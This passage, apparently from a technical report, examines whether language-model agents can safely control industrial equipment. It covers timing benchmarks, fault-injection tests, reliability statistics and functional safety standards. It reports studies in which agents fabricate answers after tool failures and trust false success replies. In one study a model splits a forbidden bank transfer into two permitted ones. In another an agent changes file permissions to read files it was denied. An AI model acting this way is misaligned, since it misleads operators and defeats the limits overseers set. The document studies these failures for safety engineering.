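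Most tests of agents pause the environment while the model reasons. *ARE* (2025) introduced the Gaia2 benchmark and contrasts it with Vending-Bench, where time advances only when the agent acts. Gaia2 simulates a smartphone with 12 apps, and time passes whether or not the agent acts. In one task, the agent asks colleagues which of them will order a cab and has to order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes.

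*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested models on time-sensitive tasks with and without the delay caused by their own reasoning. GPT-5 at high effort completed 34.4 per cent of the tasks without the delay and none with it. Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 26.7 to 8.1 per cent. With the delay, GPT-5 did better when it reasoned less, completing 2.3 per cent at low effort and 5.2 per cent at minimal effort.

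Those models date from 2025, as do the ones that *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested in three simple games. A planning agent based on DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.92 out of 1 when the game advanced one step after every 32,000 tokens of reasoning, and 0.05 when it advanced after every 4,000. At the speed measured in the paper, 4,000 tokens take about three minutes. Many industrial processes change more in three minutes than these games did in one step.

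Newer models do better, but they still complete fewer tasks when the clock runs while they reason. With the clock stopped, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70 per cent of Tang and colleagues' tasks at high effort. In the first run with real delays, they completed 14 and 24 per cent. To remove the effect of server speed, Tang and colleagues also tested every model with a fixed delay of one second per 64 tokens, and the two models completed 30 and 34 per cent.

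GPT-6 Astra completed four times as many tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort (42.7 per cent against 10.7 per cent) and decided faster. This is progress within one company's models, but Astra succeeded in all three attempts on only 36 per cent of the tasks. More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5.6 Sol did better at low effort when delays were real, whereas Kimi K3 did better at high effort when a fixed delay was assigned to each token.

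Speed alone is not enough either. Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1-sol with Jev, a model that picks from a list of options in about half a second. Sol did better in five of six games when the games paused for it. When the games kept running, Sol scored 1.51 out of 100 for progress and Jev scored 13.51. The best of the 13 models in the comparison scored only 16.62. Of the failures they could classify, Tang and colleagues attribute 41 per cent to timing, including cases where a model waited when it should have acted. The rest had causes such as misreading the task or clicking in the wrong place.

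In Tang and colleagues' games, people completed 72 per cent, compared with 31.7 per cent for the best model. GPT-6 Astra did better than people on the web tasks, completing 52.2 per cent against their 7.3 per cent. An operator may therefore react faster than an agent to a moving display but take longer to apply a page of unfamiliar rules.

None of these tests involves industrial equipment, and their designers chose tasks in which seconds matter. The models also acted directly, with no fast controller beneath them. The results are good evidence against letting an agent move the tank's valve in real time. They are much weaker evidence about how well an agent can choose setpoints, as agents did on the Korean air-handling plant, where changes took 15 minutes or more to reach the target.

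### Remedies and what they cost

Letting the agent choose setpoints is the cheapest remedy for plants that already have controllers, and it best fits the stability theory. However, the agent can do nothing about a fault that develops faster than it can reason. A setpoint also stays in force if the agent crashes, so each setpoint should expire and return the controller to the last approved value.

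**Commands and approvals should expire.** Under its contract, the write tool already discards requests more than five seconds old, which would rule out almost any command that waits for a person's approval. The application should therefore record the time of issue after the operator approves the command, and set a separate deadline for the approval. Suppose that the tank is at 70 per cent and rising by 0.2 percentage points a second with the valve 40 per cent open, and the agent asks to open the valve to 60 per cent for 30 seconds. After 24 seconds the level will pass 74.8 per cent, and the tool would then refuse the command because the predicted level exceeds 85 per cent. The operator should see a 24-second countdown. However, deadlines rush the operator, and each expired request comes back as a new one to review.

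Commands that cover more time give a slow agent longer to think. In Pan and colleagues' tests, the model coped fairly well with moderate increases in speed in a game where it planned a schedule of moves in advance. They suggest the schedule may be the reason but did not test this separately. On the tank, the agent could send several timed openings at once, although the later ones would depend on its prediction of the level.

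**The write tool should read the level again before each write.** It already does this when it predicts the level. Suppose the agent reads 70 per cent with the valve 60 per cent open and requests another 30 seconds at that opening. If the agent takes 30 seconds to make the request, the level has reached 79 per cent by then. The tool predicts a level of 89.2 per cent and rejects the request. The valve closes when the earlier command ends. This is safe, but the tank stops filling while the agent reconsiders, so a slow agent reduces production.

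Leaving this comparison to the model would be riskier, because a model can ignore a new reading. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol closed bookings for two cancelled cruises, but an update then reopened bookings for one of them. The model received the new screen six seconds later, waited ten seconds and moved on without closing them again.

In Gaia2, a notification that arrives while the model is reasoning waits until the model's next call. An alarm on the tank should interrupt the reasoning instead. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) distinguishes interruptions that cut the time available from those that bring new information. An alarm at 85 per cent would do both. The simplest way to interrupt is to cancel the call and start again with the new reading. This discards the reasoning done so far, and frequent alarms could keep the agent from ever finishing.

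Training can teach a model to take in new readings as it reasons. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do this in the game Snake. With a move every 200 tokens, a model trained on a running game scored 0.56, and adding new observations during its reasoning raised the score to 0.94. With a move every 100 tokens, adding observations made little difference (0.57 against 0.54), and the score rose to 0.90 only when they also gradually shortened the time per move during training. A plant that rents a commercial model usually cannot retrain it this way, and skill at Snake may not carry over to controlling equipment.

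**A fast model can run beside a slow one.** In Wen and colleagues' AgileThinker, one model plans continuously while a faster one reads the unfinished plan and chooses each move. As the time per move shrank, AgileThinker's score fell from 0.90 to 0.58, a much smaller drop than when the planner worked alone. The method has to run two models at once, needs tuning for each game and requires access to the planner's reasoning, which Wen and colleagues say OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not provide. The advantage also depends on the models used. In Schneider and colleagues' tests, AgileThinker built on Qwen3-4B earned 18 per cent of the reward on unfamiliar tasks, against 83 per cent for the model they trained.

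Pan and colleagues do the slow reasoning in advance. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol analyses Jev's failures, tries corrections with the game paused and writes instructions for Jev to follow. Two rounds of this raised Jev's average score from 13.51 to 24.19. In a plant, engineers could review the instructions before use, but the method needs a good simulator, and the improved score is still low. Where a conventional controller can do the fast part, it is faster than either model and much easier to verify.

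### Which positions the timing evidence supports

The case for excluding language models is strongest where the process allows less than a few seconds to respond. Protective relays, trips and fast control loops work in this range, and nothing in the tests suggests that a language model could replace them. This limit may change, since some models already answer in half a second, though none of those did well. Delay is little reason to exclude an agent from processes that change over many minutes or hours.

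Requiring human approval causes the most trouble when a process leaves between about ten seconds and a few minutes to act. The agent might act in time, but waiting for an operator can use up the margin. The operator can instead approve a range or a plan in advance. On slower processes, there is time to review each command.

Delay does the least harm when the agent acts alone within enforced limits, because the fallback does not wait for the agent. The monitor described earlier takes over at 85.5 per cent whether the agent needs four seconds or forty. If the fallback works, a slow agent reduces production but not safety. But on a process that moves as quickly as the tank, the fallback might be in control so often that the agent adds little.

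A certified interface can give the same protection, but only if its designers account for time. A plant might replace a model that takes four seconds per call with one that takes 19. If the valve stayed where the agent left it, the tank's level could rise almost five times as far between commands, and a certificate based on the first model's logs would no longer apply. If the tool instead takes its own reading and closes the valve when each command expires, a command's result does not depend on how long the model takes to issue the next one. The certificate can then remain valid, although the slower model may leave the tank idle for most of the day.

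## How much reliability testing can show, for the tools and for the agent

The calculations so far have assumed error rates, such as an agent that places 0.7 extra demands a year on the trip. An owner has to measure these rates before letting an agent run a real tank. Measurement takes an afternoon for some rates and would take decades for others.

### Three kinds of failure

A job on the tank can fail because a tool breaks, such as a valve that sticks at 40 per cent. It can also fail because the agent picks the wrong tool or enters the wrong value, such as 60 instead of 6. Finally, it can fail when every call is correct and works as intended but the plan is bad, as when the agent fills the tank just before a delivery.

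Small error rates add up over a long job. Suppose a job takes 20 calls, each tool works 99.9 per cent of the time and the agent uses it correctly 99 per cent of the time. If errors are independent and the agent never repairs one, the chance that all 20 calls succeed is

(0.999 × 0.99)²⁰ ≈ 0.80

Perfect tools would raise the 80 per cent figure only to 82 per cent, whereas cutting the agent's errors to one call in a thousand would raise it to 96 per cent. If the plan is sound 95 per cent of the time, the 80 per cent figure falls to 76 per cent.

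In practice the errors are not independent, because an agent may notice a mistake and correct it, or one wrong reading may cause errors in every later call. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) estimates how far a mistake spreads by replacing one argument with a wrong value that the tool still accepts, then comparing the result with a run of the same task without the replacement.

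### Testing the tools as software

Engineers can test a tool without the language model by sending it scripted requests. They first have to check that it works at all. In *C-World*, Xi, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a test environment from 5,571 tools on 276 MCP servers and found that being listed in a registry did not guarantee that a tool would run. They kept a tool only if the server offered it to an authorised account, a call that fitted the schema ran, and the response was usable. A tool that passes these checks can still return wrong data, as a level gauge stuck at 60 per cent would.

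The next step is to connect the tool to a simulated tank and inject faults. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) draws its faults from developers' public issue reports. These faults include tools that report success without changing anything and tools that return an old snapshot. Tests for the tank's write tool might look like this:

| Fault | What the test does | What the tool should do |
|---|---|---|
| Stale value | Supplies a level reading that is ten seconds old | Refuse to open the valve |
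| Wrong unit | Supplies the level as 0.78 instead of 78 | Refuse, because the unit or the sudden change is wrong |
| Partial success | Stops the valve at 50 per cent on its way from 40 to 60 | Report 50 per cent and not DONE |
| False success | Accepts the command but leaves the valve where it was | Report the measured position and not DONE |
| Lost reply | Cuts the connection after the command | Report UNKNOWN |
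| Repeated call | Delivers the same request twice | Move the valve once |

A range check would miss the wrong unit, because 0.78 per cent is a possible level. The tool would predict that opening the valve to 60 per cent for 30 seconds takes the tank to 11 per cent, and accept the request. The real tank would reach 88.2 per cent and set off the trip. The partial-success test shows that the contract has no result for a valve that moves only part of the way, so it needs one, such as PARTIAL.

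Simulated time can run fast, so a computer can run thousands of these requests in minutes. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests produce no wrong response, an engineer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the software handles at least 99.9 per cent of such requests correctly. That result stays valid until the code or the mix of requests changes. It does not cover the valve, which wears out and needs its own inspections.

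### What the agent does when a tool fails

Well-tested tools still fail sometimes, so how the agent responds to a failure also matters. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, planted faults while four agents worked on 30 tasks involving files, databases and web services. The agents gave the right answer in 45.6 per cent of 2,100 runs, stated a wrong answer as fact (fabrication) in 17.3 per cent, and reported a problem or gave no result in the rest. DeepSeek-V4 did best, with 67.6 per cent right and 5.5 per cent fabricated. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right almost as often, at 62.9 per cent, but fabricated 19 per cent of its answers.

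The kind of fault explained more of the variation in fabrication than the choice of model did.

| Fault | Right answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Problem reported or no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one case an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported a total of $32,000 instead of $48,750. To check that the content of the tool's reply was causing such fabrication, Kaynar and colleagues kept the fault in the same place and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2 per cent of runs when they received partial data, 19.8 per cent when they received a valid but empty result, and 16 per cent when the tool said that the data was unavailable. This is a reason for the tank's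 read tool to return an error and no number, rather than the last level it received, when it loses its connection.

Adding a stronger model to monitor the agent, along with conventional code that checked its figures, cut fabrication from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent. With partial data, the rate fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent, because the monitor started only after a visible error and partial data produces none. Instructing the agent never to invent values reduced fabrication overall, but did not help with partial data.

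Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured whether agents notice faults. Six models reported a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8 per cent when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 per cent. The 58.8 per cent figure overstates their ability to spot bad values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of trials where nothing was wrong. Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts from the same family.

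For equipment, a particularly worrying fault is a write that reports success and does nothing. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with airline bookings. The tool replied that it had changed a flight but left the booking as it was, and agents relied on the reply in 101 of 141 runs. They relied on it in all 84 runs where they had not read the booking back first, and in 17 of the 57 runs where they had.

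One model checked first in all 29 of its runs, and another in none of its 30. In a separate comparison, removing a cue to read the booking back reduced the runs with a timely check from 54 of 115 to none, and the agents relied on the false reply in all 115. These results strongly support a write tool that reads the valve's position itself and includes it in every result.

Larger tests give a wide range of results. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, and faults lowered the success rate in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 percentage points. The test was deliberately severe, with a 40 per cent chance of a fault on most calls until a run reached its quota, so the drops are not forecasts for a plant. On 50 tasks, Xi and colleagues report recovery rates from 50.6 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 90.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2.

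These benchmarks would need different scoring for a control agent. When every route to finishing a task is blocked, the agent should stop and tell a person. Chen and colleagues left such cases out of their evaluation because the benchmarks they built on give no credit for stopping, but on the tank those cases would matter most. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change file permissions in one experiment, DeepSeek-V4's success on files it was not allowed to read rose from 9.7 to 81.9 per cent. This initiative is useful in a file system, but an agent that bypassed a plant's interlock in the same way would be dangerous, so a plant's test should count the behaviour as a failure.

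Tests cannot catch some failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines failures in long runs and estimates that tests would have caught 21 per cent of them, and that an independent judge that reads evidence the agent did not use would have caught 74 per cent.

### Average success and repeated success

Most benchmarks report the share of attempts that succeed, but an agent that refills a tank every day has to succeed every time. The measure pass^k is the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed, whereas pass@k is the chance that at least one does. If an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, pass^5 is 59 per cent and pass@5 is 99.999 per cent.

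Repeated runs also show how failures are spread across tasks. The best model in the cockpit benchmark succeeded in 72.6 per cent of runs, and it succeeded in all three runs on 53.4 per cent of tasks. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded in all three runs on only about 38 per cent of them (0.726³). The model must therefore have handled some tasks dependably and failed others repeatedly. This is better for a plant than the same number of random failures, because engineers can withhold the tasks that the agent tends to fail.

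A run can finish the task and still break a rule. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) proposes joint^k, which requires repeated runs to succeed without any violation. In its customer-service tests, 97 to 99 per cent of the successful runs by Claude 3.7 broke a rule against sending a message and calling a tool in the same turn. That rule is minor, but an ordinary success rate would not reveal a dangerous violation either.

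In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define twelve measures of consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, how well an agent's confidence predicts its results, and safety. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, running each task in two benchmarks five times. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can do the same task in more ways.

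Their measure of consistency for one task is

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, and four in five score 0.36. Five failures in five also score 1, so an agent that overfilled the tank every time would count as perfectly consistent. An owner has to read this measure alongside the success rate.

When Rabanser and colleagues injected faults, most of the models lost little accuracy. This seems to contradict Kaynar and Chen, probably because the faults were different. Rabanser and colleagues injected errors in services, authentication and tool calls, which an agent can usually see, whereas Kaynar and Chen included data that was wrong or incomplete with no error to signal it. Several of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested were more sensitive to the rewording of a request than to the injected faults, so two operators who ask for the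 same refill in different words might get different commands.

They leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare, severe violations. They also had to discard 24 of one benchmark's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. A plant that writes its own tests should expect to find mistakes in them too.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures agents by the length of task they can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need. An agent succeeds half the time on tasks at its 50 per cent time horizon, and four times in five at its shorter 80 per cent horizon. If a model had a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours and were equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, its 80 per cent horizon would be about five hours and its 99.9 per cent horizon less than a minute and a half. Real agents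 need not fail at a constant rate, but an agent with a long horizon can still be unreliable on short jobs. METR's tasks also come mainly from software work, so its horizons are weak evidence about running a tank.

### Whether tools change how a model behaves

If a model correctly answers questions about a plant's rules, a developer might conclude that it will follow them when it has a write tool. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested this assumption on a simulated bank whose rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger payments. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B received the same requests without tools, with a transfer tool that allowed violations, and with one that blocked them.

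With a tool, Llama made or attempted a forbidden transfer on 63 per cent of plain requests and 85 per cent of ambiguous ones, such as those that described the transfer as an internal correction. Mistral broke no rules on plain requests but broke them on 76 per cent of ambiguous ones. Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules. Mistral did in up to 18 per cent of cases, although the paper's abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant.

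In one example, a user asked for a transfer of $2,000. The model refused when it could only reply in text, but when it had the transfer tool, it sent $1,000 twice. An agent controlling the tank could similarly request two 30-second openings after the write tool has refused one of 60 seconds. The write tool would still be safe because it predicts the level again for each request.

The size of the effect is uncertain. A model without a tool cannot make a transfer, so the study compares advice in one condition with actions in the other. Both models are old, and the study used only one kind of task. Yu and colleagues report that Llama attempted violations in 82 per cent of its arithmetic-heavy runs and completed them in 41 per cent, and they attribute the difference to blocking. But 41 is exactly half of 82, and only one of the two tool conditions let violations through, so the gap may just reflect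 how they counted the runs.

The study is still a good reason to test a model with the tools it will have in use, and to record both the commands a filter refuses and those it allows. An agent that attempts a forbidden command every day is relying on the filter daily, even if the tank's record shows no failures.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose an agent completes n independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. For large n, that is approximately

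p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. The same formula gave the earlier bound of 0.29 per cent for Baheri and Wei's 1,050 clean episodes. Such bounds are precise enough for some purposes. For example, the tank's trip is allowed to fail on up to 0.5 per cent of demands, and engineers can support the claim that it meets this limit with 600 clean trials under realistic conditions.

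For an agent that runs continuously, the same formula gives the number of hours it has to run without a dangerous failure.

| Rate to be shown | Hours without a failure | Time on one tank |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| One in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| One in 100,000 hours, HSE's limit for ordinary control systems | 300,000 | 34 years |
| One in 1 million hours, the minimum for SIL 2 | 3 million | 342 years |

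If the agent fails once during testing, the total time needed to support a claim of one failure in 100,000 hours rises to 54 years.

The owner of the tank can accept one demand on the trip from the agent every ten years. Showing by observation alone that the agent meets this limit takes 30 years without a demand. If the AI company replaces the model after three months without a demand, the evidence is still compatible with as many as 12 demands a year. Observation must then start again, because the old model's record is not a sample of the new one's behaviour.

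Two 1993 papers made this argument about software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no practical amount of testing can establish the failure rates that life-critical systems need. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours, for which the formula requires more than 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed that if all we know about a system is that it has run for a given time without failing, we can give it roughly even odds of running that long again without failing.

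All these figures hold only if the test conditions match those in which the agent will work. A thousand refills on quiet nights are weak evidence of how it will behave during a leak. Al-Refai and colleagues emphasise defining the conditions a system is designed for, detecting when it has left them and then switching to a safe fallback. The agent's reliability outside those conditions needs separate evidence.

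### Pooling, simulation and independent protection

**Several sites can pool their operating hours.** A hundred identical tanks would accumulate 34 years of operation in about four months, while the seven facilities that have deployed Osprey would need nearly five years. Pooling assumes that all sites use the same model, tools and instructions, face similar conditions and report every failure, but each Osprey facility can choose its own model. Pooling can also hide a dangerous site. If 99 tanks never fail and one with a bad gauge fails nine times a year, the average across all 100 is still about one failure in 100,000 hours.

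**Simulation can supply the test hours much faster.** At one command every 30 seconds, 300,000 hours contain 36 million decisions. If each takes four seconds, a thousand copies of the agent could finish them in under two days. But the simulator may not produce rare events as often as the real plant does, or respond to the agent's commands as the plant would.

Xi and colleagues compared their real tools with a simulation in which a language model generated the tools' replies. They report that the two ranked nine agents similarly, with a correlation of 0.883. But the overall scores in their tables give a correlation of only 0.6, with GPT-5.2 rising from seventh place to third, so they may have ranked the agents by a different measure. Even a simulator that ranks agents correctly can give badly wrong failure rates. A physical model of a tank should do better than a language model imitating software,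 but only for the faults built into it.

Engineers can also save time by simulating only dangerous situations. Suppose that leaks, stuck valves and similar events threaten an overflow ten times a year. The agent can then mishandle at most one in 100 of them to stay within one demand every ten years, and 300 trials without a failure would support that. This approach requires a complete list of dangerous situations, trials in realistic proportions and a good estimate of how often the situations arise. It also assumes that the agent creates no danger on an ordinary day. With a new model, the engineers would repeat the 300 trials instead of waiting 30 years.

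**Independent protection reduces how reliable the agent needs to be.** The owner wants at most one overflow in 1,000 years, and showing this directly would take 3,000 years without an overflow. With a trip that fails on 0.5 per cent of demands, the agent only has to keep demands on the trip to one in ten years. A filter with fixed rules can take over part of that task, and engineers can test it as ordinary software.

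Multiplying the rates assumes that the agent and the trip do not fail for the same reason. Suppose 1 per cent of the demands the agent causes come from a stuck gauge that also disables the trip. That adds 0.001 overflows a year, which doubles the total to one in 500 years. To show from experience that the share is below 1 per cent, the owner would need about 300 agent-caused demands without a shared failure, which again takes 3,000 years at one demand every ten years. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to backup programs written by separate teams, whose independence is as hard to test as the reliability of the whole system. The evidence for independence therefore has to come mainly from the design, such as a float switch with its own wiring.

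## What safety standards and laws require of an agent with control tools

Engineers have designed independent protection for decades, and safety standards set out how to do it. Most of these standards predate language models. They set requirements for a function, such as keeping the tank below 90 per cent, and engineers must show that their equipment meets them. An owner therefore has to prove different things about an agent depending on whether it advises, controls or protects.

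### Separation and credit in a process plant

*IEC61508 Guide* notes that under IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, a safety system may be separate from the control system. If the owner removed the tank's trip and relied on the controller to prevent an overflow, the controller would become a safety system and have to meet a SIL. With a separate trip, the controller and an agent that chooses its setpoints can both remain ordinary equipment.

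In return, the owner can claim very little reliability for anything on the control side. Ed Marszal, an engineer who has worked on the committees for IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, reads out two of its limits on the podcast of his consultancy, Kenexis. Under clause 8.2.2, analysts may not assume that a control system causes dangerous failures less often than 10⁻⁵ per hour, the same figure HSE uses. Under clause 9.3.2, if the control system also serves as a layer of protection, the owner can claim that it reduces risk by a factor of ten at most, which means assuming that it fails on at least one demand in ten.

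Marszal thinks the first limit is pessimistic. Most companies round it to one failure per control loop every ten years, so a small plant with 100 loops would average ten failures a year. He still defends it, partly because 10⁻⁵ per hour is the boundary of SIL 1. An owner who claims a lower rate has to design, test and document the controller as safety-grade. Marszal's other reason is that staff can generally change ordinary control loops without a formal review. This reason applies even more to an agent, since a facility that runs Osprey can replace the language model by changing one setting.

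The factor of ten also limits the tank's runtime filter. Suppose the agent proposes a dangerous opening once every two years. The owner can assume that the filter stops nine in ten of these, which leaves one demand on the trip every 20 years. Three thousand test requests without a failure would support a much better figure for the software, but the owner cannot use it unless engineers build the whole filter, including its sensors and valve, to a SIL. If the agent pushes against the filter's limit every day, the risk depends on how often the filter breaks, and the 10⁻⁵ limit applies instead of the factor of ten.

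Owners cannot get around this by adding more layers to the same control system. According to Kenexis, clause 9.3.4 allows at most two items in an accident scenario to depend on that system, and the cause of the accident can be one of them. If the agent's bad setpoint goes through the control system, the setpoint is the first item and the filter is the second. A high-level alarm on the same system then gets no credit, even if the operator would probably respond to it.

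A layer also gets no credit if it relies on the part that failed. In Marszal's example, a furnace's control system protects the tubes by turning down the burner when the flow of liquid through them drops, but it gets no credit if a faulty flow sensor caused the problem.

IEC 61508 offers little help to engineers who want to use AI inside the safety function. The 2010 edition's tables of software techniques advise against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, explains that AI development differs so much from the methods in conventional standards that engineers need other arguments to show that AI is safe. British regulators accept arguments from first principles where no standard fits, but IET recommends caution when the consequences could be severe.

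### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is the main attempt to fill this gap. It is a technical report, so it informs engineers but sets no requirements. It notes that established functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid its use. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

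TR 5469 gives an example classification scheme whose first criterion is how close the AI is to the safety function. The tank examples below are illustrations.

| Usage level | Position of the AI | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, with automated decisions possible | An agent decides when to shut the inlet in an emergency |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automated decisions | An agent checks the trip's sensor for faults |
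| B1 | Used only to develop the safety system, with automated decisions possible in the resulting function | An agent writes the trip's program |
| B2 | Used only to develop the safety system, without such decisions | An agent writes the program for the trip's status display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An agent changes setpoints and so changes how often the trip must act |
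| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and controls on its behaviour | An agent writes monthly reports from copied data |

The scheme then sorts the technology by how well engineers can verify it. Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards. Class II cannot fully meet them, but engineers can identify extra methods, such as further testing, to compensate. No such methods were known for Class III when ISO and IEC published the report, so at levels A to C there is no recognised way to reduce its risk sufficiently. At level D, existing standards are enough for any class.

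One system can contain components of different classes. A neural network's software libraries may be Class I while the trained network is Class II or III. A simple formula whose parameters engineers chose can be Class I throughout.

A language model that a plant rents from an AI company probably belongs in Class III. TR 5469 sets acceptance criteria for collecting data, learning from it and producing outputs. The plant can test the outputs, but it usually knows little about the training data and cannot change how the model learned. The case for Class II is stronger if the model receives a few readings in a fixed format and chooses from five valve openings, because engineers can then estimate its error rate statistically. They would still have to show that the test readings resemble those from the real tank.

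At levels A to C, all learning has to finish before the system goes into use. An AI company that updates its model without telling the plant would break this condition. An assessor would have to decide whether the agent's use of memory also counts as learning. If the agent saves notes after each job and reads them before the next, its behaviour can change even though the model has not.

KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, objects in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* that the usage levels in the draft report ignore the risk of the whole system. An agent that changes a tank's setpoints is at level C whether the tank holds water or petrol, so the levels cannot replace a hazard analysis.

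### Classifying three agents on the tank

**An agent that only advises can be at level D, C or A, even though a person makes the final decision.** If it reads copied data to plan next month's maintenance of a paint store, it is at level D. If it advises the operator on setpoints, its advice can change how often the trip has to act, which puts it at level C. An agent that gives early warning of an overflow is also at level C if the plant would be safe enough without the warning. If the safety case relies on the operator responding to that warning, the agent is part of a safety function, which puts it at level A.

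**An agent that changes setpoints in a system protected by an independent trip is at level C.** The report's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. If the language model is in Class III, the scheme has no recognised set of methods for it, even with an independent trip.

The owner could try to reach level D by adding a filter with fixed rules. But level D requires the agent to have no effect on the safety function, and each time the filter fails, the agent can still place a demand on the trip. An assessor might accept this if the effect is negligible, or might insist on level C.

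IEC 61511 supports a more convincing argument. The owner can treat the agent as a cause of accidents, assume that it makes as many dangerous requests as the equipment allows, and design the filter and trip to handle them. The owner then doesn't have to prove that the language model reduces risk, because nobody claims that it does. A plant could use this argument to justify letting an agent act alone within enforced limits. The same argument could justify a certified interface, provided that the interface meets a SIL whenever the owner claims more risk reduction for it than for ordinary control software.

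**An agent that performs the safety function is at level A1.** The report offers no methods for doing this with a Class III model. An engineer would also have to show that the agent meets the failure rate for its SIL and always acts in time. The available evidence on testing and speed does not support either claim.

Engineers could add conventional protection around the agent. TR 5469 describes three designs: a simpler backup that takes over, a supervisor that keeps the AI within safe limits, and several AI systems that vote. For the tank, the Simplex fallback is the backup and the barrier filter is the supervisor. If either can prevent an overflow whatever the agent does, it is the safety function, and the agent again performs only ordinary control.

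*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) presented a draft of the report that reserved voting among models for cases in which engineers had neither a backup nor known limits. The published report treats a backup, known limits and voting as alternatives, any one of which may be enough. The draft's order suits language models better, because three copies of one model may all misread the same maintenance log, and models from different companies may share mistakes if they learned from similar text.

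The report also warns that using a person as the supervisor may add risk. In its example, a driver takes over from an automated car because it seems too cautious, not knowing that the road is icy. An operator might likewise override an agent that has a good reason to fill the tank slowly. The report suggests showing the supervisor a simulation of each decision's likely outcome, much like the prediction in a good approval request.

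Test results can contribute to the hazard analysis in all three cases. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) suggests measuring how often an agent takes unsafe actions, whether it asks for confirmation when it should and whether a person can interrupt it. It offers these measures as evidence for a safety analysis, not as a safety standard. The rate of unsafe actions could help the owner estimate how often the trip will have to act.

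### A successor that sets requirements

ISO and IEC are replacing TR 5469 with TS 22440, a series of technical specifications that can set requirements. Part 1 contains the requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project record from DIN, the German standards body. Part 2 gives guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and Part 3 gives examples.

The series covers the same three subjects as the report: AI inside a safety function, conventional protection around an AI system, and AI that helps to develop safety functions. It also covers AI that helps to verify safety functions. BSI's summary also includes security threats that can affect safety. According to DIN's record, engineers should use the specification together with functional safety standards, so a process plant would still need to follow IEC 61511.

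ISO/IEC registered the project for Part 1 in May 2024. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record. National bodies can still request changes after that stage. Owners can use the drafts to prepare, but they should check which part and version a supplier's claim of compliance refers to before accepting it.

### Two meanings of "tool"

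In IEC 61508 and in DO-330, the aviation standard on qualifying tools, a tool is software that engineers use to build or check a system. IEC 61508 has three classes for tools that cannot affect the safety system while it runs:

- T1: the output cannot become part of the running program. A text editor for requirements is an example.
- T2: the tool tests or checks the program, so it can miss a fault but cannot create one.
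- T3: the output can become part of the program, as a compiler's does.

DO-330 has five qualification levels. The strictest applies to tools that could introduce an error into the most critical aircraft software.

For the tank's agent, a simulator that engineers use to test the filter is a T2 tool, because a fault in it could hide an unsafe response. The analyser that Doshi and colleagues used to check their rules would also be a T2 tool. A language model that writes the trip's program would be a T3 tool.

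In aviation, a tool needs qualification only if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output in the usual way. A language model could therefore draft code without being qualified, if engineers review and test the code as if a colleague had written it. The evidence of safety would come from that checking, so the engineers would have to do it properly. This is probably the easiest way to use a language model in safety work today.

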